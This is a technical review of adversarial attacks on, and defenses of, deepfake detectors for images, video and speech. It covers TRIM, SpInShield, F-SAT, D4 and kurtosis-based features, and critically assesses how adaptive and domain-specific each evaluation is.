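Another defense replaces the detector's feature extractor. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) used a version of CLIP already tuned to resist small pixel changes in general images. This raised AUC from 0.0% to 75.7% under a strong transferred attack at 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on UnivFD against an attacker with full access. On the ProGAN dataset, the defended detector classified 80.96% of clean images correctly, 76.63% under Carlini–Wagner and only 3.36% under PGD. The defense thus looked useful against a transferred pixel attack and almost useless against white-box PGD, though the two groups used different measures (AUC and accuracy) and different images.

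Access explains less of the gap between Carlini–Wagner and PGD, since both attacks had it. Carlini–Wagner keeps the L2 norm of the change small, while PGD can change every pixel by up to 8/255, four times the 2/255 limit used to tune this version of CLIP. Calling both pixel-space attacks hides this difference in norm and size, which probably decided the result. The numbers are also somewhat doubtful, because a second version, tuned at 4/255, matched the first exactly in both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, which would be surprising for two different networks.

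### TRIM and its adaptive tests

TRIM needs no training. It examines a detector's output for signs of attack, and when it finds any, it inverts the verdict.

TRIM's first stage computes the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, of the probabilities that the detector gives to "real" and "fake". Entropy is zero when one label has probability 1 and highest, at about 0.69, for a 50–50 split. Gradient attacks tend to push entropy below its level on ordinary images, and score-based attacks tend to push it above. TRIM therefore inverts any verdict whose entropy lies outside a chosen range.

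Images that pass go to a second stage, which blurs them slightly, crops them at random and mirrors them. TRIM compares the detector's probabilities before (p) and after (q) these changes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q). It reverses the original verdict if the divergence exceeds a threshold, which is 1 for CNNSpot. Suppose the detector initially gives a 99% probability of "real". If that drops to 30%, the divergence is 1.14 and the verdict becomes "fake". If it drops only to 60%, the divergence is 0.46 and the verdict stays "real".

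Averaged over the six attacks and four detectors, TRIM was 91.97% accurate on the ProGAN dataset and 83.96% on GenImage. Every other defense averaged much lower. TRIM's lowest accuracy was 48.03%, for the frequency-based detector FreqNet under AutoAttack on GenImage.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two attacks that they call adaptive, PGD with the limit lowered to 1/255 and Carlini–Wagner set to stop as soon as the verdict flips. Both were designed to keep the entropy in its normal range, and both did. With only the entropy stage, CNNSpot's accuracy on the ProGAN dataset was 34.80% against PGD and 4.03% against Carlini–Wagner. With both stages, it was 92.07% and 90.83%, so the second stage works against attackers who don't account for it.

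But both attacks optimized the perturbation against the detector alone, without the blur, the crop, the mirroring or the divergence threshold, so neither took TRIM's second stage into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for an attack built with knowledge of the complete defense, and by that standard these tests are adaptive to only half of TRIM. With NPR on GenImage, TRIM was 92.01% accurate without an attack and 99.41% accurate under the second "adaptive" one, which also suggests that the attack was not adapted to the complete defense.

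The inversion rule also creates a risk that these tests did not cover. CNNSpot's upper entropy limit is 0.1, which corresponds to about 98% confidence. If the detector correctly calls an image fake with 90% confidence, TRIM changes the answer to "real". An attacker could therefore succeed by lowering the detector's confidence without changing its verdict.

For NPR and FreqNet, the second stage only mirrors the image, because blurring and resizing would damage the fine detail these detectors rely on. TRIM therefore omits its only spectral filter for the detector that depends most on frequencies. Zhang and colleagues always mirror the image, so the "random" stage is deterministic for these two detectors.

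None of this proves that TRIM would fail, but there is precedent for caution. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defenses whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single method worked on all of them, and they had to tailor each attack to the defense.

### What makes a perturbation transfer

How well a transferred attack works depends on how much the target detector has in common with the one the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

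Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured how well perturbations transfer between seven detectors, using PGD with a limit of 16/255 and keeping the domain, norm and algorithm the same throughout. Depending on the pair, a perturbation made on one detector lowered another's AUC by 0.6% to 99.3% of its original value. Perturbations mostly transferred well between detectors built on CLIP, for example, but hardly affected some of the convolutional networks. Perturbations also transfer among detectors that judge an image by its reconstruction, which Demchenko and colleagues attribute to the principle these detectors share.

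Perturbations computed on several detectors at once depended much less on architecture. They lowered the AUC of each detector left out of the computation by 54.7% to 97.6%. Eddoubi and colleagues then released a benchmark of such images and tested nine more detectors on it. Their AUC fell by 12.6% to 81.1% at the same limit. The researchers say that a detector that fails the benchmark is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against an attack made for it.

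*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* tested five face detectors. PGD succeeded in 99.6% of cases against the detector it was computed on and in 89.8% against detectors of another design. When the attacked faces came from a different dataset, success fell to about 66%, and sharing a design no longer helped the attack. All the detectors had the same training data, so the drop reflects unfamiliar pictures rather than different training. The change of dataset affected defenses more. Training the detectors on all three attacks cut average attack success from 85.7% to 1.1% on familiar faces. On unfamiliar faces this protection disappeared, and the same attacks in the same domains succeeded 59.1% of the time, compared with 53% without the training.

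*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, September 2026) separates these factors best. The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of fakes. They used two pixel attacks at 8/255, AutoAttack and a version of Carlini–Wagner that optimizes the perturbation over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. The table gives the increase in attack success, in percentage points, when two detectors shared a property and the others were held fixed.

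| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family of design | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The kind of similarity that matters most therefore depends on the attack algorithm, even when two pixel attacks have the same limit. Keeping the network design secret might help a defender against one attack but do little against the other.

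Average success was low, at 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the other attack, but these averages are misleading because at least one available perturbation worked on 64.48% of images. Mamede and colleagues computed this figure per image, as *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends for combining attacks, and excluded detectors that shared the target's exact design or had been trained on all of its training fakes. The figure is an upper bound, since a real attacker would need feedback from the target to know which perturbation to use. The detectors were fairly weak, averaging an AUC of 75.3% on clean images that included every kind of fake, so stronger ones might resist better.

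### Whether domain matters when access is the same

RAID and the 2026 study used only pixel changes with a p = ∞ limit. Their transfer results show that success can vary greatly within one domain, but not how much it would vary between two, so they don't show that domain is unimportant. Measuring the effect of domain would require an experiment that holds the attacker's access fixed and changes the domain.

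In Guo and colleagues' test of JPEG compression, both attackers had the same knowledge, since they saw only the model's decisions, and restricting the search to low frequencies was enough to defeat the defense. In Jia and colleagues' transfer tests, hybrid perturbations also did far better than pixel perturbations when both were computed on ResNet.

The effect is not always that large. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* reports a test of detectors trained on two of the three attacks and then exposed to the third. When left out of training, FPBA succeeded in 35.7% of cases, and PGD and FGSM each succeeded in 29.7%. The attacks differed in strength to begin with, so the reductions in success rate are more informative. These were 58% for FPBA, 59% for FGSM and 70% for PGD. By this measure, an unfamiliar domain (FPBA) was no harder for the detectors than an unfamiliar one-step pixel attack (FGSM).

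An attacker's knowledge of a spectral filter affects which frequencies the perturbation occupies. An attacker who computes a pixel perturbation through the filter will concentrate it in the pass band, as in the four-pixel example, without having to choose a domain. A spectral defense should therefore look much better against transferred pixel attacks than against white-box ones. Gu and colleagues gave the attacker full access in some of their tests of SpInShield.

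## Tests of spectral defenses against pixel attacks, and of the reverse

Gu and colleagues trained SpInShield on spectral changes to video, then tested it against pixel attacks that used full access to the trained network. Other researchers have run comparable experiments on speech, still images and object classifiers.

### How SpInShield learns to ignore temporal amplitudes

Before building the defense, Gu and colleagues checked what nine existing video detectors rely on. The Fourier transform of 16 frames at 25 frames per second separates brightness fluctuations into eight frequencies, from about 1.6 to 12.5 cycles per second. They used a notch filter to suppress a narrow band of these frequencies, leaving the other frequencies and all phases unchanged. The largest drops in AUC relative to unfiltered video were 41.2% for recurrent networks, which process frames one after another, 36.8%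 for convolutional networks and 30.6% for transformers. The detectors evidently depended on the strength of fluctuations in particular bands. Removing such a band hardly changes the picture. In a later test with random notches, filtered frames scored 0.996 out of 1 for similarity to the originals.

The small network that attacks SpInShield during training, the learned spectral adversary, multiplies the amplitude of each frequency in each patch of the face by

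exp(0.6 · tanh(g)),

where g is the network's output for that patch and frequency. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the factor lies between 0.55 and 1.82. All pixels in a patch get the same factors. The zero frequency always gets a factor of 1, so each pixel keeps its average brightness over the clip. The phases stay fixed, except where a pixel value would leave the valid range. The adversary learns to increase the detector's error and to move its internal features away from those of the original clip, with a penalty for factors far from 1. Gu and colleagues update the adversary and the detector in turn, so the adversary keeps finding new weaknesses.

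The detector's encoder is VideoMAE V2, a large pretrained video network. Two copies with the same weights process the original clip and the altered one, and the detector has to classify both correctly. One additional loss compares the two predictions. If p and q are the predicted probabilities for the original and the altered clip, the loss is

½ · [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the probability of "fake" drops from 90% to 60% after the change, the loss is about 0.27. If the predictions agree, it is zero. The other loss concerns the encoder's features. A second small network tries to tell from them which clip the adversary altered, and the encoder learns to make this impossible.

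Gu and colleagues trained SpInShield on FaceForensics++ and tested it on six other datasets with four fixed kinds of spectral attack: masking random bands, cutting notches, tilting the spectrum toward high or low frequencies, and adding noise to the amplitudes. SpInShield's average AUC was 88.9%, compared with 67.6% for SLF, the best of the other detectors. The next table shows how much each part of the training contributed.

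| Version | Average AUC under spectral attack (%) |
|---|---|
| VideoMAE V2 alone | 57.83 |
| With random noise on the amplitudes | 63.22 |
| Full training, but with fixed random changes instead of the adversary | 78.37 |
| Without the loss on predictions | 79.89 |
| Without the loss on features | 81.50 |
| Complete SpInShield | 88.94 |

The fixed random changes were about as strong as the adversary's, so the gain of more than ten points came from actively searching for weaknesses. When Gu and colleagues applied a simple temporal low-pass filter by smoothing the training videos over time, the AUC of four other detectors under spectral attack rose by only 1.4 to 3.7 points.

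All four attacks change amplitudes but not phases, as the training adversary does, and none uses the detector's gradients. Gu and colleagues also ran a white-box attack that optimizes the amplitude changes for each video. SpInShield's AUC fell to 66.01%, only 6.56 points above the next best detector, DFD-FCG. This attack could multiply an amplitude by 0.61 to 1.65, a narrower range than the adversary had in training. So SpInShield lost much of its protection even against the kind of change it was trained on when the attacker adapted to it.

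### SpInShield under pixel attack

Gu and colleagues used white-box PGD with 20 steps as the pixel attack and ran it separately on SpInShield and on DFD-FCG, which adapts a different pretrained network to faces. SpInShield had not been trained on this attack. The table gives average AUC in percent.

| Detector | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpInShield | 93.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 |
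| DFD-FCG | 91.7 | 67.3 | 57.1 |

SpInShield kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing (50%) at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and about one third at 4/255. DFD-FCG kept 41% and 17%. Some protection seems to carry over from temporal amplitudes to pixels, but SpInShield is still quite vulnerable. Even the larger limit, 4/255, is only half the 8/255 common in tests on images.

In the SpInShield test, PGD attacks the whole defense, because SpInShield discards its adversary after training and is then an ordinary network. Spectrum alignment, feature squeezing and TRIM are harder to test, because they process the input or the verdict while the detector is in use, and an attack has to take those extra steps into account. But PGD was the only pixel attack in the SpInShield test, and a stronger one might lower both detectors' scores.

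A pixel attack can also make changes that the spectral adversary cannot. Suppose a patch flickers by one gray level, so that its brightness in frame t is c + cos(ωt). An attacker who may change each pixel by up to two gray levels can add −2cos(ωt), which leaves c − cos(ωt). This reverses the phase and keeps the amplitude. SpInShield is trained only on changes that alter the amplitudes and keep the phases. The attacker can also add a fine pattern that averages to zero within the patch, whereas the spectral adversary applies the same factors to every pixel in the patch.

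SpInShield may be sensitive to such phase changes because it makes better use of phase than other detectors do. When Gu and colleagues removed all amplitude information, SpInShield's AUC was 79.6%, and no other detector exceeded 64.5%. But a blink or a turn of the head changes brightness by many gray levels, and an attacker limited to changes of two gray levels cannot reverse the phase of that movement. If SpInShield has learned to use such movements, that could explain why it keeps part of its accuracy under pixel attack.

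SpInShield's lead over DFD-FCG may also come from the detectors' different pretrained networks. A test of this would run the same pixel attack on VideoMAE V2 without the spectral training. Gu and colleagues compared SpInShield with this plain network on unattacked video, where the AUCs were 93.3% and 78.1%, respectively, and under spectral attack, but not under pixel attack. Some indirect evidence suggests that the training matters. Under the optimized spectral attack, the plain network's AUC was 46.73%, well below DFD-FCG's 59.45%, so VideoMAE V2 does not seem especially robust by itself. It could still withstand pixel changes better than DFD-FCG, so it is too early to credit the whole 11.9-point lead at 2/255 to spectral training.

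Gu and colleagues did compare SpInShield with the plain network on ordinary video processing. They compressed videos heavily three times, removed noise, and reduced the frame rate from 25 to 10 frames per second before restoring it. AUC was 83.28% for SpInShield and 58.80% for the plain network. Spectral training thus appears to help considerably against pixel changes that are not designed to fool the detector.

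### Training a speech detector on high frequencies

A digital recording is a list of samples, numbers that give the level of the sound wave at successive moments. A waveform attack adds a small δ to these samples, as a pixel-space attack adds δ to color values. In both cases, the attacker can choose the frequencies of the change. Audio experiments can therefore show whether spectral training protects against changes to the raw signal, although speech and images have different forensic traces.

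Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, tested RawNet3, a speech detector that takes the raw waveform as input, on recordings with more and more of the low frequencies removed. Its accuracy on real speech began to fall markedly only when the filter's cutoff reached about 4 kHz, and its accuracy on fakes at about 6 kHz. The detector was relying on high frequencies, which an attacker can alter without listeners noticing. Zhang and colleagues rejected a low-pass filter as a remedy because they found that low frequencies, although more robust, contain too little evidence to train an effective detector.

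Their defense, F-SAT (frequency-selective adversarial training), keeps the high frequencies and trains the detector on attacks against them. It first cuts the recording into short windows and applies the Fourier transform to each. This gives a magnitude |X|, another word for amplitude, and a phase φ for every frequency in every window. F-SAT then searches for a damaging change δ to the magnitudes and forms the new spectrum

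X′ = (|X| + Dδ) · e^(iφ),

where D is 1 for frequencies between 4 and 8 kHz and 0 for all others. Finally, it converts X′ back to a waveform and trains the detector on both the original and the attacked recording. The error on the attacked recording gets a weight of only 0.1, to protect accuracy on ordinary speech.

Zhang and colleagues compared F-SAT with ordinary adversarial training on the waveform. Both started from RawNet3 with RandAugment, which adds random filters, noise and other distortions to the training recordings. The table gives the percentages of real and of fake recordings that each version classified correctly. The attacks are two-step white-box PGD. The results for the frequency attack are averages over four frequency ranges.

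| Training | No attack (real / fake) | Waveform attack (real / fake) | Frequency attack (real / fake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 96.1 / 75.9 | 97.9 / 3.5 | 80.4 / 8.3 |
| With RandAugment | 97.6 / 94.7 | 74.7 / 66.1 | 63.0 / 57.3 |
| RandAugment and waveform training | 94.7 / 82.5 | 87.1 / 12.4 | 66.5 / 15.2 |
| RandAugment and F-SAT | 97.5 / 96.4 | 90.2 / 88.0 | 93.3 / 91.5 |

The reported gains from F-SAT are 30.4% under frequency attack and 18.3% under waveform attack. These figures appear to be percentage points, although they do not match the table exactly. The average of the table's accuracies for real and fake speech rises from 60.2% to 92.4% under frequency attack (about 32 points) and from 70.4% to 89.1% under waveform attack (about 19 points). The relative gains would be 54% and 27%.

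Waveform training reduced the share of waveform-attacked fakes that the detector caught from 66.1% to 12.4%, and also reduced accuracy on unattacked recordings. This contradicts a strict version of the domain view, since training on frequencies protected the detector against waveform attacks but training on the waveform did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform attacks disrupt most of the features that separate real from fake speech, which makes the training task too hard. CNNSpot collapsed similarly under adversarial training. But other researchers have trained detectors successfully on raw-signal attacks, so the choice of settings may also explain the failure.

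Much of F-SAT's protection against waveform attacks seems to come from training on magnitude changes, whatever the frequency band. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on high frequencies covers these attacks because they often add high frequencies. If that were the whole reason, training on the full range from 0 to 8 kHz should protect the waveform less well than training on 4 to 8 kHz, but average accuracy under waveform attack was almost the same, at 88.7% and 89.1% respectively. The narrower range mainly improved detection of unattacked fakes, from 81.8% to 96.4%. Keeping the phases fixed may also be important, because accuracy on unattacked speech fell substantially when the researchers trained on high-frequency phase changes instead.

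An attack with only two gradient steps is weak. Zhang and colleagues also tried five steps from two starting points, with the same limits. The table gives the mean of the accuracies on real and fake speech.

| Attack | RandAugment only | With F-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform, white-box | 36.3 | 72.9 |
| Magnitudes, 0–8 kHz, white-box | 11.3 | 66.5 |
| Magnitudes, 2–8 kHz, white-box | 17.1 | 82.6 |
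| Magnitudes, 4–8 kHz, white-box | 35.7 | 94.5 |
| Magnitudes, 6–8 kHz, white-box | 67.8 | 95.4 |
| Waveform, transferred from a different model | 95.5 | 97.5 |

F-SAT still doubled accuracy under waveform attack, but the resulting 72.9% is well below the 89.1% in the weaker test. It protected best in the band it was trained on, with 94.5% accuracy when the attacker could change only 4 to 8 kHz and 66.5% when the attacker could change all frequencies. The more likely cause of this drop is the lower frequencies, which F-SAT's training does not perturb. A wider band also gives the attacker more magnitudes to change, but widening it from 6–8 to 4–8 kHz lowered accuracy by only about one point. In this respect, the domain view also applies to frequency bands within a domain.

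The last row supports the view that access matters more. A waveform attack transferred from a different model hardly affected the detector even without F-SAT, but the same attack with full access reduced accuracy to 36.3%. Testing only transferred attacks would have made F-SAT look almost unnecessary.

### D4 and attacks that see only verdicts

D4 is older than SpInShield and F-SAT. Hooda and colleagues built it from four models, each using a different part of the image's cosine frequencies, and adversarially trained each one. They tested it on bedroom images generated by a diffusion model. The attacker saw only the detector's verdicts and could submit up to 50,000 queries per image, which would have cost about $50 to $75 on a commercial service.

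Of six attacks, a random search called SurFree was the most successful, getting 28% of the fakes past D4. With the same adversarial training, 93% got past a single model that used the whole spectrum. The most successful attack on an adversarially trained ensemble of pixel-based networks worked in 97% of cases. Splitting the spectrum therefore added protection beyond that of adversarial training alone. However, the Boundary attack succeeded slightly more often against D4 (8%) than against the single model (6%). D4 was also somewhat worse at detecting unattacked fakes. Its average precision, which measures how consistently a detector ranks fakes above real images, was 93%, compared with 98% for the single model.

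These pixel attacks are weaker evidence about transfer between domains than they seem, because they limited the Euclidean size of the change, and that limit allows the same changes whether size is measured in pixels or in frequencies. A limit on the largest change to any pixel would have been a better test.

Hooda and colleagues used such a limit only in an additional experiment on CIFAR-10, with an improved version of PGD. At a limit of 1/255, a four-model D4 classified 59.8% of the small photographs correctly, compared with 1.7% for a single full-spectrum model. D4's accuracy fell to 1.2% at 4/255 and to zero at 8/255. They suspect that photographs of animals and vehicles lack the redundancy across frequencies that makes D4 work on fakes. That is plausible, but D4's theory also gives limited reassurance against an attacker with gradients, because it shows that an attack can succeed in fewer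 independent directions, and such an attacker needs only one. Hooda and colleagues left white-box attacks on the forensic version to future work.

They also tested a frequency-domain attack that subtracts the average spectral difference between fakes and real images. D4's average precision barely changed, at 92%. Blurring left it at 93%, while adding random noise to the pixels reduced it to 78%. D4 was more robust to these two spectral changes than to pixel noise, even though the noise was not optimized.

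All the optimized attacks tried to make fakes pass as real. D4 could be more vulnerable to attacks that try to get a real photograph flagged as fake. If one "fake" vote from its four models is enough to flag an image, the attacker has to fool only one of them.

### Retraining on one audio edit at a time

In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) made a larger set of comparisons using simple edits that required no optimization or knowledge of the detector. They altered recordings in 17 ways, including echo, background music, filters and pitch changes. They then retrained a speech detector, W2V2, on one edit at a time and tested each version on all 17.

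The table shows some of the results on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and fake speech. Each number above the last row is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same detector trained without edits. The last row gives that detector's accuracy. "Added tones" means extra energy at random frequencies up to 4.3 kHz.

| Retrained on | Echo | Random noise | Added tones | High-pass filter | Low-pass filter | Pitch shift | Time stretch |
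|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | +32.6 | +5.0 | +0.1 | +4.8 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Random noise | +0.1 | +21.6 | +3.6 | +8.8 | +1.7 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Added tones | −1.0 | +18.3 | +3.6 | +2.2 | +1.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| High-pass filter | 0.0 | +6.0 | +2.6 | +36.3 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Low-pass filter | −2.1 | +11.4 | +1.6 | +3.4 | +4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pitch shift | +4.8 | +2.1 | −0.1 | +5.4 | +0.5 | +23.1 | +29.1 |
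| Time stretch | +6.0 | +2.1 | −0.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 | +24.1 | +33.7 |
| Accuracy without retraining (%) | 59.9 | 74.7 | 94.8 | 50.8 | 89.8 | 55.0 | 51.5 |

Training on echo helped greatly against echo but little against other edits, as the domain view predicts. On MLAAD, a newer multilingual collection, it raised accuracy on echo by 38.1 points and changed accuracy on every other edit by between −2.4 and +3.3 points.

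But the domain of an edit does not reliably predict which other edits training on it will protect against. High-pass and low-pass filters are both spectral changes, but training on the high-pass filter raised accuracy by 36.3 points on high-pass-filtered recordings and by only 0.4 points on low-pass-filtered ones, where accuracy was already 89.8% and had less room to improve. Added tones are a frequency-domain change and random noise is a waveform change, yet training on tones raised accuracy on noisy recordings by 18.3 points, almost as much as the 21.6 points from training on noise itself. Training on tones helped less on MLAAD, where the two gains were 8.0 and 26.6 points.

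Retraining on either pitch shift or time stretch raised accuracy on both by 23 to 34 points. Müller and colleagues think this is because stretching a recording also alters its pitch, and the detector is more sensitive to pitch than to speed. They made both edits with the software library librosa, which shifts pitch by stretching the recording and then resampling it. A simpler explanation may therefore be that the detector learned to tolerate the artifacts of stretching.

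Average accuracy can also hide an increase in one kind of error. Without retraining, W2V2 correctly classified only 11% of pitch-shifted real speech, because it labeled nearly all pitch-shifted speech fake. Retraining on pitch shift raised that accuracy by 81.6 points but lowered accuracy on pitch-shifted fakes by 35.4 points. This made it much harder to get real speech labeled fake (framing), but easier to pass fakes off as real (evasion).

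Training on all 17 edits raised average accuracy from 82.0% to 94.9%, and training on nine of them raised it to 94.6%. Müller and colleagues chose those nine using results on the same test attacks, so the comparison probably overstates how well the smaller set works. Protecting against a fixed edit is also easier than protecting against an attacker who optimizes each change, as the tests of SpInShield's amplitude training showed.

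### Diffusion purification against frequency attacks

Researchers have mainly tested diffusion purification on pixel attacks. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested whether it also removes changes to an image's spectrum. They used three ImageNet classifiers, which recognize objects in photographs: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT, a transformer; and Swin-B, which they describe as a hybrid.

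Their attack can change an image's magnitudes M, its phases φ, its pixels, or several of these together:

x′ = F⁻¹(M · δ_mag · e^(i(φ + δ_phase))) + δ_pixel,

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. In place of a fixed limit, the attack has a penalty for the Euclidean distance between the altered image and the original, whichever component it changes. The magnitude and phase attacks are therefore more like pixel attacks than a frequency attack with a limit on each coefficient would be.

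The resulting perturbation was concentrated at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at middle and low frequencies for the other two classifiers, so purification was tested against more than high-frequency noise. Amerehi and Healy report that it was effective against both spectral and pixel attacks, with robustness up to 772% higher than for the unprotected classifier. This relative gain is hard to judge without the starting accuracy, since it would raise an accuracy of 8% to about 70% but an accuracy of 2% to only about 17%.

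Purification begins by adding random noise, which affects all frequencies equally. This is one reason to expect it to work in several domains, but it protects against some perturbations better than others. Suppose the purifier adds very strong noise to a 256 by 256 image, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range. A wave with an amplitude of one gray level has its energy in two Fourier coefficients, each about twice as large as a typical coefficient of that noise, so it would still stand out in the spectrum. Whether the wave reaches the classifier then depends on whether the diffusion model treats it as part of the picture or as noise. An attacker who knows about the purifier could look for patterns that it preserves.

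Amerehi and Healy say they computed each perturbation on the classifier and then purified the attacked image. The attacker therefore had white-box access to the classifier but did not adapt to the purifier. Other purification defenses have lost most of their robustness under adaptive attacks, and this experiment gives no reason to expect frequency attacks to be an exception.

Purification reduced accuracy on unattacked photographs by 8.62% for ResNet-50, 5.60% for ViT and 6.79% for Swin-B. Losses of this size may be acceptable for an object classifier, but purification left CNNSpot, a forensic detector, close to chance on unattacked images. The experiment on object classifiers shows that a defense can handle both pixel and frequency changes when the evidence used for classification survives purification. The evidence a forensic detector uses may not survive.

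### Results across domains

The table lists the tests discussed here and the earlier result for spectrum alignment. The measures differ, so results can be compared within a row but not between rows. For F-SAT and waveform training, accuracy is the average for real and fake speech.

| Defense | Domain trained on | Domain tested on | Attacker access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpInShield | Temporal amplitudes | Temporal amplitudes, fixed changes | None | AUC 88.9%; SLF 67.6% |
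| SpInShield | Temporal amplitudes | Temporal amplitudes, optimized changes | White-box | AUC 66.0%; DFD-FCG 59.5% |
| SpInShield | Temporal amplitudes | Pixels, 2/255 and 4/255 | White-box | AUC 79.2% and 65.0%; DFD-FCG 67.3% and 57.1% |
| F-SAT | Magnitudes, 4–8 kHz | Magnitudes, 0–8 kHz, five steps | White-box | Accuracy 66.5%; 11.3% without F-SAT |
| F-SAT | Magnitudes, 4–8 kHz | Waveform, five steps | White-box | Accuracy 72.9%; 36.3% without F-SAT |
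| Waveform adversarial training | Waveform | Magnitudes, two steps | White-box | Accuracy 40.9%; 60.2% without it |
| D4 | Separate sets of cosine frequencies, with adversarial training | Pixels, Euclidean limit | Verdicts only | Highest attack success 28%; 93% for one full-spectrum model |
| Spectrum alignment | Image spectra | Pixels, FGSM at 8/255 | Transferred | 85.0% of fakes caught; none without the defense |
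| Retraining on echo | Echo | 16 other audio edits | None | Changes of −1.6 to +5.0 points; +32.6 on echo itself |
| Retraining on added tones | Audio frequencies | Random waveform noise | None | Accuracy up 18.3 points |
| Diffusion purification of object photographs | No attack | Magnitudes, phases and pixels | White-box to the classifier, not adapted to the purifier | Robustness up to 772% higher in relative terms; clean accuracy down 5.6% to 8.6% |

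## Defenses against latent-space attacks, backdoors and watermarks

Filters and adversarial training mainly address noise added to a finished image. An attacker can also alter the generator before it makes the image or poison a detector's training data. A watermark can change a detector's classification even without an attacker. In these cases, a filter may have no noise to remove and may weaken evidence that the detector needs.

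### Kurtosis as a defense against altered generators

*An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* describes an attack that adjusts a generator's weights. A text prompt such as "a smiling face" sets the content, and the attacker tunes the weights until a substitute detector classifies the generated images as real. As with a change to the latent code, there is no clean original for a filter to recover.

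In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on faces from this attack. Six had accuracies between 48.7% and 66.0%. D3, which compares an image with a copy cut into shuffled patches, reached 81.9%.

Their defense gives detectors a new kind of evidence, the kurtosis of an image's cosine coefficients. Kurtosis measures how often a quantity takes extreme values. For a coefficient X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

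E[((X − μ)/σ)⁴],

where E denotes the average. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The steps by which a generator enlarges its picture leave a few large spikes in the spectrum, and kurtosis reacts to these far more than variance does. Suppose that 0.1% of the coefficients have ten times the usual standard deviation. The variance then rises by about 10%, while the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 27.

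Shahjahan and colleagues expect the attack to leave these spikes because the substitute detectors that guide it respond mainly to image content and to energy at low and middle frequencies. The attacker therefore has reason to correct averages and variances but not kurtosis. The generator also keeps its upsampling layers. A low-pass filter would remove much of the evidence that this defense uses.

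The average kurtosis was 3.17 for 741 real images and 22.4 for 925 attacked fakes. These averages cover only images that one of the paper's improved detectors had already classified correctly, so they probably overstate the difference.

With the defense, D3's accuracy on attacked images rose from 81.9% to 97.15%, although Shahjahan and colleagues did not train the defended version on such images. They did train it on unattacked faces from StyleCLIP, the text-guided face editor used to make the attacked images, whereas they tested the original D3 with its published weights. The original was only 80.8% accurate on unattacked StyleCLIP images, so the attack itself seems to have done it little harm, and familiarity with StyleCLIP faces may explain part of the gain.

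There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that kurtosis helped D3. The system applies the cosine transform across three sets of features, taken from the image, its shuffled copy and an estimate of its noise, rather than across the image's pixels. Each kurtosis therefore summarizes three numbers, and the kurtosis of any three numbers that are not all equal is exactly 1.5. For 1, 2 and 3, for example, the squares of the deviations from the mean average 2/3, the fourth powers of the deviations also average 2/3, and the kurtosis is (2/3)/(2/3)² = 1.5. If the code follows the published description, this feature is constant and cannot separate real images from fakes.

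Shahjahan and colleagues credit kurtosis for the improvement because accuracy was only 79.6% when they stopped at the third moment, skewness. But they ran no such comparisons after adding the noise features. The version that reached 97.15% includes the noise features, so those may account for the difference.

The results for five older detectors are better evidence because, for them, the cosine transform does run over the image or over the residual left after the detector reconstructs it. The table shows the fall, in percent, in the share of fakes caught, before and after the improvement. Column headings give the substitute detector that guided each attack.

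| Detector | EfficientNet | ViT | CLIP-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | 57.4 → 27.8 | 53.4 → 16.8 | 88.4 → 9.8 |
| DE-FAKE | 26.9 → 3.6 | 28.6 → 8.5 | 40.5 → 11.6 |
| CNNSpot | 40.1 → 15.4 | 32.2 → 10.5 | 70.9 → 15.0 |
| Resynthesis | 44.6 → 23.2 | 37.4 → 16.2 | 74.0 → 24.9 |
| Patch-Forensics | 43.4 → 30.9 | 34.1 → 23.3 | 72.8 → 58.6 |

Every loss shrank, though Patch-Forensics still lost more than half under the strongest attack. These figures do not include false alarms on real images, so a detector that flagged every image as fake would show no loss.

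The defense also depends on attackers ignoring kurtosis. In a preliminary experiment, Shahjahan and colleagues made the attack match the kurtosis of authentic images in each frequency band. The share of fakes that the improved DCT detector caught then fell by about 30%, a larger drop than under any of the three attacks in the table.

### The noise attacks left out of the evaluation

Shahjahan and colleagues excluded two noise-based attacks, the RAID benchmark and StatAttack, from their main tests because they judged the images to be poor in quality. They measured quality by Kernel Inception Distance, which is lower when a set of fakes is more like a set of real images. RAID's images scored 0.026, compared with 0.008 for a set of images from the work that introduced the generator attack. The researchers could not score StatAttack's images because they were not public.

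The comparison is a weak reason to leave out noise, because RAID contains a lot of abstract art, which would differ from ordinary photographs even without an attack. It would be fairer to compare each RAID image with its own unattacked version. Also, someone spreading a fake may accept some visible noise.

Because of this exclusion, the main results don't show whether the defense withstands pixel-space attacks. In a supplementary test, Shahjahan and colleagues ran the improved D3 on RAID, where average precision rose only from 85.7% to 87.25%, compared with 97.95% on the attacked StyleCLIP faces. The RAID test used only a transferred attack, which was not made against the improved D3 itself.

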